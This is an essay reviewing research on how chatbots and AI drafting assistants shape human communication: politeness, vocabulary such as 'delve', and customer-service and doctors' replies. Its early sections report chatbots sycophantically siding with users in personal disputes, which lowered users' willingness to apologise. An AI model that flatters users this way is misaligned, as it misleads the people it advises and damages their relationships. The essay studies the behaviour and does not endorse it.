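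Those tests set out to provoke sycophancy. In ordinary use it seems to be less common, at least with Claude. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic had an automated grader, itself a Claude model, examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. People argued with Claude most often on that subject, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Anthropic then trained its next model, Opus 4.7, on invented relationship conversations built around such arguments. The new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when given the beginnings of real conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic cautions that it cannot credit the improvement to the new training data, because so much else changes between versions.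 These figures predate the flagship models that the leading companies released in late 2026.

Personalisation has the opposite effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The profile raised that rate by 7 percentage points, more than anything else they tried. A chatbot with stored information about Marta may therefore be more likely to take her side than one without it.

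### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers most readers had blamed. They then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. On seven-point scales, everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their behaviour.

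| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences in points between people with a sycophantic adviser and people with a critical one. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people knew the history and had more at stake. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Whether the adviser's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these judgements. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

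People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic adviser. In the live chats they rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training chatbots on this kind of approval would reinforce their sycophancy.

However, the experiments had no neutral adviser. The preprint's instructions for the live chats told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference must therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, and the design can't show how much. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Other researchers compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made participants no more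 likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that flattery alone has less effect than the table implies.

All of these measurements came within minutes of the advice. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone.

### Three weeks of agreement

The comparison with a neutral chatbot comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The main experiment randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot were meant to have twelve conversations about personal matters, mostly situations in which they had done or were considering something unwise. About 84% of them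 completed all twelve.

The sycophantic group became somewhat less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent just as much time with others. They still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, though this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in intellectual humility (the readiness to accept that one might be wrong) or in how understood they felt by other people.

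Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13, and the participants with the smallest difference tended to be the least satisfied. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel understood, so this explanation is less certain than the drop in satisfaction. Another of their experiments gives it some support. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to talk it over.

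The trial is among the better evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how people see their relationships, because it compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and lasted longer than an afternoon. But the effects were small, and although people's feelings about others changed, there was no sign that they treated anyone differently. Because the trial ended when the conversations did, it also can't show whether participants' satisfaction recovered.

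### Whether users see through it

Marta might object that she went to the chatbot for comfort and knows it flatters people. Evidence supports the first part of her objection. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. So people can want the support without mistaking it for good advice. Users also seem to dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra flattery. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, people found a version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model, but rated deliberately flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

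Cheng and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although the text was the same. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but flattery affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

Participants may not have noticed the flattery. Those in the live chats called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and in the experiment with labels, people who considered their adviser objective were affected more. Telling people that a reply comes from an AI also doesn't warn them that the AI will take their side whatever they say. Ibrahim and colleagues list such warnings among the remedies that still need testing.

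Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with different versions of a chatbot. People who talked to the version that put accuracy first were more likely than users of the ordinary model to come away less sure of their opinion. Participants changed their minds about equally often with every version, which might seem to favour Marta. But a chatbot that agrees with people gives them no reason to change their minds, so flattery could have affected them without changing that count, which makes confidence a better measure.

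## Whether habits of talking to machines carry over to people

People often worry that machines change their manners as well as their feelings about one another. Marta gives her drafting tool dozens of orders a day, such as "shorter" or "less formal", and never says please, so she might start to address her colleagues that way. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle warns that people could get used to "dictatorial language" with AI and then use it on one another without realising. Some parents already complain that their children do this. Some people also claim that those who read machine prose all day begin to talk like it.

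### Copying a partner and practising commands

Speakers tend to shift, mostly without noticing, towards the vocabulary and style of whoever they are talking to. This is called accommodation, and people do it with machines too. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people match a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believe the partner is a computer, perhaps because they doubt it will understand a different word.

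Reinforcement would make curt commands to machines more frequent, because leaving out "please" saves effort, the machine still carries out the command and nobody takes offence.

Accommodation would make Marta more courteous and long-winded, because chatbots tend to be both, while practice at giving commands would make her curt. She should also accommodate to the next person she talks to, which would undo the first change unless the chatbot's words had become easier for her to recall. A habit of giving commands should instead reappear mainly in settings that resemble the original one, so Marta would be more likely to snap at a junior colleague in a chat window than at her mother over dinner.

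### How people address machines

People are blunt with chatbots. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Anthropic's software to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5% of them blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. These figures have no human comparison, though, and people may be just as blunt when asking a colleague to convert a file.

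*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Emotional intensity did not differ significantly, so customers seem to have been less courteous to chatbots without hiding how they felt. The messages came from early in each exchange, which suggests that customers were blunter with chatbots from the start rather than becoming so during the conversation. But the study did not assign customers to agents at random, and people who contact a chatbot may have simpler problems or less time.

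*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues in which 1,684 people carried out text-based tasks with an AI in mid-2024. Participants became less polite as the session went on, and their politeness fell faster than that of people talking to people. The decline was slower when the AI had a human-like picture. Politeness rose briefly at the start of a second task, so people were probably dropping courtesies as they settled into each task, as they might with a familiar colleague, rather than losing the habit altogether.

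*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), another analysis of chat logs, suggests the opposite. Users seldom thanked the chatbot in their first message but did so more often by the fourth. Some of that increase may come from conversations ending, since people typically say thank you in their last message.

In tests by Mehta and colleagues, polite prompts improved the quality of answers by up to 11%, but the benefit varied between models and languages, and an assertive tone worked best in Spanish. Few users would notice such an inconsistent benefit. They may be influenced more by a machine that openly reacts to their tone. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which voice assistants that graciously corrected rude users made them more polite, though users who felt morally judged tended to resist.

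Evidence on accommodation comes from Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, who used logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. The study measured how much more often a feature, such as a negative word, appears in replies to messages that contain it than in replies generally:

Convergence = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

People seem to adapt their word use to a chatbot about as much as they do to one another. This can be scored by how much more often someone uses a type of word when replying to a message that contains it than they do overall. A person who uses a negative word in 30% of messages overall, but in 38% of replies to messages that contain one, scores 0.08, which is the average for negative words among English-speaking users. Across all types of function word (small words such as "the", "of" and "not"), users averaged 0.035 with ChatGPT.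 People talking to people scored between 0.02 and 0.036 in two other collections, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats.

ChatGPT adapted its language to its users much more than they adapted theirs to it. For common nouns, its accommodation score was 0.44 and theirs was 0.14. A user who writes curtly may therefore get replies closer to their own style, which would weaken any influence the replies have in making the user more courteous.

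Findings differ on what happens as a conversation continues. Blevins found no consistent trend. But *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) found that neighbouring messages kept growing less alike in 15,881 ChatGPT conversations, whereas in 10,784 conversations between people the similarity levelled off. Its similarity score combines shared vocabulary, function words, markers of rapport and emotional tone, so the score can fall even if users keep echoing the chatbot's function words at the same rate. Neither result supports the idea that people grow steadily more like a chatbot the longer they talk to it.

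All of these studies observed how people behave towards a machine. To test for carry-over, researchers also have to observe how the same participants talk to other people.

### A cue word for children

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a study led from the University of Washington, used an invented word, "bungo", so that any child who said it must have learned it in the study. An animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told 22 children aged five to ten that it sometimes spoke too slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. All of them learned to use the word, 14 without a reminder.

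The children then talked to a second animated character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom sometimes slowed down in the same way. Nobody reminded the children of the word. Parents repeated the test at home, usually within a day, and emailed the result.

| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second animated character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
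| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

So children can pick up a phrase from a machine, use it with people, and still be using it when they get home. But the children treated their parents differently from the machines. They said "bungo" to the characters matter-of-factly, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Several parents described the word as an inside joke. Most children waited politely for the researcher to finish the slow question, and some tried not to laugh.

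Most children could evidently tell which listeners the word suited, although they always spoke to the researcher last, and in an interview, which may have made them more reserved. Children also pick up silly words from classmates, and the study had no group that learned the word from a person, so it can't show whether words learned from a machine carry over more easily.

The University of Washington (2021) publicised the study as a sign that parents might not need to worry about voice assistants making children bossier. Hiniker and colleagues did not measure bossiness, but the study offers some reassurance because the children distinguished so readily between listeners. However, "bungo" was a new word that they learned in one session, and nobody had taught them that it was rude. A child who has given a voice assistant orders every day for years has had far more practice, and dropping "please"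 is less noticeable than shouting a nonsense word.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Researchers can track vocabulary in far more people because early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words, most famously "delve". Learning from human feedback may be partly responsible, since experiments cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* link it to the overuse. If so, the tastes in words of a small group of paid raters may have spread to people who have never used a chatbot.

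A rise in the use of "delve" in writing is weak evidence of a change in habit, because people may paste in AI-drafted text without adopting its vocabulary. Speech is better evidence only if it is unscripted. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found more chatbot-style words in 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers there often work from prepared notes that a chatbot could have drafted.

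Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, dealt with this problem by selecting unscripted podcasts. The current version of their study runs to April 2026. They required at least two speakers who took turns, and trained software to recognise spontaneous speech from signs such as hesitations and self-corrections. Its classifications matched those of human judges about 90% of the time. The selection left 824,634 English-language episodes, about 737,000 hours of talk. Some guests will still have prepared answers with a chatbot, but far fewer than the speakers in a collection of lectures.

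To identify ChatGPT's favourite words, the researchers had it polish texts that people had written before its release, then compared the two versions. They also needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" had ChatGPT never existed. For this they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course as "delve" over the previous six years:

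Expected useₜ = w₁·y₁ₜ + w₂·y₂ₜ + w₃·y₃ₜ + …

Here each y is the share of episodes in month t that contain a given comparison word. The weights w cannot be negative and add up to 1. The researchers excluded close synonyms and chose words that ChatGPT neither overused nor underused. As an invented example, if the weighted mix predicts "delve" in 2% of episodes and the word appears in 2.88%, it is 44% more common than expected.

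Science and technology podcasters used "delve" more than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval for the excess of 22% to 63%. None of 100 comparison words departed as sharply from its own prediction. The excess was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. It was only 9% in a sample covering all subjects, and sports podcasters used the word slightly less than predicted. This is roughly what one would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of AI-edited text.

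Other words increased along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls and 8 became less common. The evidence was strong for 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases.

### Fashion or influence

Words also come into fashion without ChatGPT's influence, and some of the words it uses especially often may already have been spreading. The synthetic control partly accounts for this, because the comparison words had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the test with 28 earlier dates, treating each as if it were the release date. On average, the words ChatGPT uses especially often showed no change in trend at any of them. A fashion that began at the end of 2022 could still explain the result, but it would have to affect dozens of unrelated words that ChatGPT also uses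 often.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, comparing episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common, but only 5 of the increases and 2 of the decreases were statistically significant. On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura's figure, but it was too rare in this smaller collection to rule out chance.

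Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase. The significant rise in "align" may have occurred because technology podcasters now talk about aligning AI with human values. The study also sampled the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but Lex Fridman's episodes grew longer and supplied about 31% of the later words, compared with 21% of the earlier ones. Some of the change may therefore reflect the vocabulary of one host and his guests.

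By the most recent six months in Yakura's data, use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample covering all subjects. OpenAI's newer models had also largely stopped using the word, but less exposure would only return it to its old level. The further drop suggests that speakers had begun to avoid a word that now made them sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than expected.

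Even so, podcasts cannot show who learned a word from a chatbot. A guest might have picked up "meticulous" from an AI-edited article or from another guest. Evidence that talking to a chatbot is enough to pick up its words comes from an experiment that Yakura and colleagues ran with 496 people.

### Mugs and cups

Participants played 12 rounds of a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and they had to pick it out. Then they described the picture aloud. The researchers had chosen pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", and randomly assigned which word of each pair the chatbot would use. During the game, participants used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym.

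Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures for a future human player, without the chatbot. The figures were still 58% and 23%, so about four-fifths of the difference remained. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

This is the clearest evidence of carry-over from a machine to speech meant for people, because participants were randomly assigned the words they encountered. It shows imitation rather than conditioning, since nobody rewarded participants for using the chatbot's words. But the test was part of the same game, so participants might reasonably have thought that the next player would know the pictures by those names. It also came minutes after they had finished talking to the chatbot. The effect was about as large as in studies of two people talking, so the chatbot did not seem to influence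 vocabulary more than a person would. A popular chatbot could still have much more influence overall than any one person, because it talks to so many people.

### People who become like robots

A broader theory has less evidence behind it. In 2026 the journal *AI & Society* published a paper on "robotoid humanness", the idea that customers who deal with human-like service robots become more robot-like as the robots become more human. The paper sets out a framework for how robots' behaviour might reinforce, reshape or destabilise customers' views of themselves, but it includes no tests on people. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* still presented the idea in its headline as something that research suggests.

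The theory could still be right, but the customers who wrote less politely to chatbots don't show that it is. They were adjusting to the listener, as people do when they speak differently to a toddler and a judge. Their behavior would be evidence for robotoid humanness only if they later wrote to human agents in the same clipped style, and Zhang and Yu did not track whether they did.

So far, researchers have demonstrated carry-over only in vocabulary. Adults reused a chatbot's words when describing pictures to another person, and children tried a machine's cue word on their parents, mostly as a joke. The podcast studies make it likely that some chatbot words have also spread into everyday speech. None of these experiments tested whether giving curt orders to a machine makes people curt with one another, and the children's restraint with a stranger gives reason to doubt that this happens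 automatically.

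## How AI drafts change the way professionals communicate

Podcasters had to pick up "delve" and remember it before they could say it. AI writing assistants at work can spread a manner of speaking more directly, because the assistant writes the words and the worker only has to send them, as Marta did with her effusive email to a customer.

A developer trains an AI drafting assistant on messages that the employer considers good, often those of its most successful staff. While a worker is dealing with a customer, patient or colleague, the assistant suggests a reply, which the worker can send, edit or ignore. If many workers accept its suggestions, their messages become more alike. To find out whether the workers have also learned to write that way, researchers have to look at what they write without the assistant.

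### Spreading the experts' manner

The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It took place at a large American software company whose support agents, mostly in the Philippines, answer small businesses' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. They then trained it further to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right documentation and avoided unprofessional language. A typical suggestion was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap".

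The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, though only 1,636 of the agents appear in the data while using the tool. Two employees of the AI firm ran all the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers used this staggered rollout to estimate the tool's effect:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems that agent i solves per hour in month t. δₜ is the effect of anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season. αᵢ is how good the agent is in general, and Xᵢₜ is time in the job. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, β is the effect of access, and εᵢₜ is chance variation. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November and Ben, who is equally experienced, has to wait. If Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.4 problems an hour while Ben goes from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimate of β is 0.3.

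Agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a rise of 15%. Managers scheduled the training and might have chosen agents who were about to improve anyway, but the gains were similar for 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an early pilot.

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth gained nothing, and their chats got slightly worse, with fewer problems resolved and less satisfied customers. New agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. One would expect this pattern of gains if the tool passed on the best agents' methods, which those agents already knew.

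The agents' writing changed too. The researchers used software to turn each agent's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and compared two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

On this measure, 1 means the same meaning and 0 means no relation. High-skilled and low-skilled agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. A single agent's messages from different months scored 0.67 before the rollout, so by that standard the two groups closed about half the gap between them. The low-skilled agents accounted for most of the change. But the measure depends on what people write about as well as how they write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

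They also had a language model grade how clear the agents' English was and how American it seemed. Both scores rose, especially in the Philippines. Filipino agents often wish customers a blessed day, which is correct English but uncommon in American customer service. Some of the rise may therefore come from agents dropping their own courtesies.

Customers became noticeably more pleasant after the agents began using the AI assistant. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of customers' messages rose by 0.18 from 0.14, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, previously made in about 6% of chats, fell by nearly a quarter. The tone of the agents' own messages barely changed, because it already averaged 0.89. The company had trained them to be friendly long before the assistant arrived, so extra warmth probably doesn't explain the change in customers.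 Faster answers and clearer English are likelier explanations. In surveys after the chats, customers were no more likely than before to recommend the agent.

### When the assistant crashed

An agent who sends an expert's phrase suggested by the AI may have learned from it or merely clicked on it. Several system outages, lasting from minutes to hours, let researchers test whether agents had learned. In one, on 10 September 2020, an engineer at the AI firm ran a test that crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from its usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If agents had only been clicking, they should have returned to their old speed during the outages, or become even slower if their skills had declined.

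Customer support agents who had used the AI assistant for three months handled chats clearly faster during outages than they had before they got it, even though they were again working alone. After one month of use, they were not much faster during outages. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing the customer respond well. That would be reinforcement, but the study did not vary how customers responded, and agents who followed many suggestions may have been quicker learners to begin with.

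The outages were an imperfect experiment because they were rare and probably coincided with different kinds of chats. Estimated time savings were larger during outages (15–25%) than when the assistant was working (10–15%), and agents would be unlikely to do better without help than with it. The analysis is good evidence that agents learned to solve problems faster, but it measured only how long chats took, so it doesn't show whether they kept using the assistant's friendly phrases.

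### A randomised trial at Alibaba

A larger trial in China followed how the conversations changed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, with 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents could send its text with one click or edit it first.

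| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Technical support, in chats of about 40 minutes | Refunds, returns and deliveries, in chats of about 8 minutes |
| Who got the assistant | Depended on a training schedule | Decided at random |
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customers' ratings | No significant change | Up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
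| Problems solved | No significant change in the share resolved | No change in repeat contacts within three days |

The effects at Alibaba look small partly because many agents ignored the assistant. On an average day, agents used it in 29% of their chats, and 18% of agents never used it. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points and use by 22.8 percentage points. The researchers divided the first figure by the second (0.042 / 0.228) to estimate that going from never using it to using it in every chat would raise ratings by about 0.18 points. This assumes that access makes no difference to agents who don't use the assistant, and agents who never used it showed no significant change.

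With the assistant, agents sent more messages for each one the customer sent. They also answered faster at the end of the chat, after the assistant had stopped offering suggestions. Customers wrote shorter and simpler messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes" or "OK". This could be a relief for customers, who no longer have to explain everything, or it could mean that they went along with the agent's version of the problem. They were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Alibaba had not changed its rules on what agents could offer, so a better conversation couldn't get a customer a bigger refund.

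The trial's findings on agents' wording are the most relevant to whether the assistant changed their writing habits. While the assistant was making suggestions, agents' messages were longer and used a richer vocabulary. Later in the same chats, when these agents were mostly writing for themselves, the researchers found no significant difference between their wording and that of agents without the assistant. The researchers could have missed small differences, and the end of a chat calls for different words than the beginning. But if the assistant's style had become a habit, it should have shown up in these later messages.

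As in the American study, the weakest agents gained most. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest starting ratings and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. The top agents also took longer to reply, apparently because they spent more time in other customers' chats. The ratings figures may exaggerate the contrast, because agents with very low or high ratings one month tend to score closer to the average the next, with or without a new tool. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant improved by 0.80 points on average. The 0.81 estimate can therefore be right only if similar agents without the assistant barely improved, which would be surprising.

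### Doctors' replies to patients

Patients send doctors a growing number of written questions through online portals, and many hospitals now offer doctors AI drafts to start from. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) collected 146,681 sets of messages from about three months at Stanford, each containing a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply.

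Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 52 volunteer doctors in San Diego. Half got AI drafts at once and half three weeks later, and 70 colleagues who had not volunteered were a further comparison group. With drafts available, replies were 18% longer. Doctors spent 22% longer reading messages, since they had a draft to read as well, and did not spend significantly less time replying.

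The paper prints a few of the drafts next to what the doctors sent. In these examples, the doctors kept the friendly remarks and changed the medical advice. One patient had mentioned a sore elbow and a knee that had got better. The draft contained a sentence expressing pleasure about the knee and a suggestion of an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee word for word, but advised against an X-ray until she had examined the patient. Another doctor kept the draft's good wishes for the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, but rewrote the part about a prescription.

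Three examples aren't enough to show that this is typical, and a simulation in Boston had a different result. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer specialists answer questions from invented patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 and the edited versions 160.

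The edited replies also contained much the same kinds of advice as the drafts. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts more often explained the condition, suggested things patients could do for themselves and said what to do if things got worse. They less often told patients to come in for an examination. The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Some of that agreement may be an improvement, since 34-word replies leave a lot out, but the doctors may have agreed because they had all read the same draft. They judged that about 8% of the drafts could have caused severe harm or death if sent unedited, mostly because the drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

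A draft can shape a doctor's advice as well as its tone. The effect is probably weaker in real practice, where doctors know their patients and are responsible for the consequences. Many doctors also ignore the drafts. In one American pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, clinicians used only 20% of them. But clinicians who do start from a draft may keep most of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a hospital outside the English-speaking world, found that clinicians chose the draft as a starting point 58% of the time. When they kept more than a tenth of its text, they kept 86% on average.

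*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) proposes that doctors write the first draft of a reply and use AI to make it more empathetic, which would leave the judgement to the doctor. In its sample of 163 patients' questions, 91% could not be answered properly without the patient's records, so a model drafting from general knowledge would often have to guess.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

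Even a suggested phrase of a few words can affect what the writer thinks. In an experiment described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, 672 people read the CVs of "Jennifer" and "John", two closely matched candidates for a financial analyst job. They then wrote an evaluation of each from memory while an AI assistant suggested phrases. The phrases were always neutral for John, but for Jennifer they were neutral, warm ("supportive in group settings") or about competence ("analytical and logical approach").

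Evaluators who saw neutral or warm phrases for Jennifer recommended a significantly lower salary for her than for John. When the phrases were about competence, the gap largely disappeared. Evaluators were then more likely to see her as someone who could lead, but less likely to think they would enjoy working with her. The assistant influenced these opinions only by suggesting phrases, which most evaluators accepted. Writing from memory must have made that easier, because they couldn't check the phrases against the CV, but managers often write performance reviews from memory too.

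The researchers chose the slant in this experiment, but in ordinary use the person asking for a draft can influence it without meaning to. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that earlier research had found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other avoided them. Four language models tended to produce plainer and less formal text when given the first version.

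This evidence doesn't support the claim in some press coverage that AI makes women sound worse at work. Plain writing is often better, no colleague or recruiter read the drafts, and the models were old by the time the paper appeared. A less noticed finding is that the drafts were equally polite, even though the first version of the requests contained at least seven times as much polite language as the second. The models seem to have matched the level of politeness to the kind of document, regardless of who was asking. If Marta's brusque colleague and her gushing colleague both use the drafting tool, their customers may not be able to tell them apart.

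### Returning to unaided writing

Support agents learned from their assistant when they followed it, but following an assistant is different from handing it the whole task. Lee, Yin and Jia compared the two in an experiment with 269 professionals, mostly in human resources, communications and management. Everyone did two writing tasks resembling their daily work. For the first, the researchers assigned some to write unaided, some to develop their own ideas with an AI, and some to copy and paste the AI's text. Everyone did the second unaided.

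Tkacik (2026) reports in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* that after the first task, people who had pasted AI text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who had written unaided. They also had nearly 10% less confidence in their ability and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. But their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with what they had produced were up to 29% higher.

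When they went back to writing unaided, they lost that pleasure. They were now 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written unaided both times, and they still felt less capable and found less meaning in the task. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas were much like those who had never used it.

Tkacik reports this as a sign that people cannot easily undo the damage by going back to working without AI, but a session of 20 to 30 minutes is too short to show that. The second task began a few minutes after the first, so people who had just seen a polished AI text might well have been disappointed with their own. A week later, they might have forgotten the AI text. Lower satisfaction also does not show that they wrote any worse. A separate experiment with 408 people (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, *Beyond Performance*, 2026) also found that using AI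 reduced people's sense of ownership and meaning, but less so among those who were happy in their jobs.

Few workers are told to paste everything an AI assistant drafts, but they may gradually move toward doing so. At Alibaba, agents sent the assistant's text unchanged about three times as often as they edited it. Over the four weeks, the unedited share kept rising while the edited share stayed about the same. Agents at the software company also followed more suggestions as the months went by. Even so, new agents there were less likely to quit if they had the assistant, which suggests that a job with an AI assistant need not feel meaningless. This comparison is weaker than the others in the study, because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

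### Sympathy that nobody felt

Hochschild argued that emotional labour was hard because workers had to produce the feeling, or at least act it. An AI draft does some of that work for them. One of the San Diego doctors liked the drafts' "empathic tone" and said it "makes me feel better sending it", which could be a mild form of deep acting, with the software supplying the script. Others found the drafts "overly nice". In the American pilot where clinicians used a fifth of the drafts, they saved no time but reported less exhaustion. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement, but the drafts could plausibly have helped by sparing clinicians the effort of sounding kind to many patients a day. None of these studies measured whether doctors or agents felt more or less sympathy for the people they wrote to.

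It is harder to say whether the recipient loses anything. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier research, readers often find AI replies more empathetic than doctors' own, but it is unclear whether they would find them authentic. People tend to be suspicious when they know a writer used AI. In a study of 1,100 people by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, described in The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026), participants doubted the sincerity of writers who used AI for more than light help, even when the message seemed professional.

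Senders have little reason to mention that they used AI. In a survey of 727 people by the University of Chicago researchers, writers' odds of thinking they should disclose AI use were nearly 80% lower than readers'. If half of readers wanted disclosure in some case, about one in six writers would. The San Diego hospital added a line to each message saying that software had written part of it and the doctor had reviewed it. This is honest, but it may reduce the comfort the draft was meant to give.

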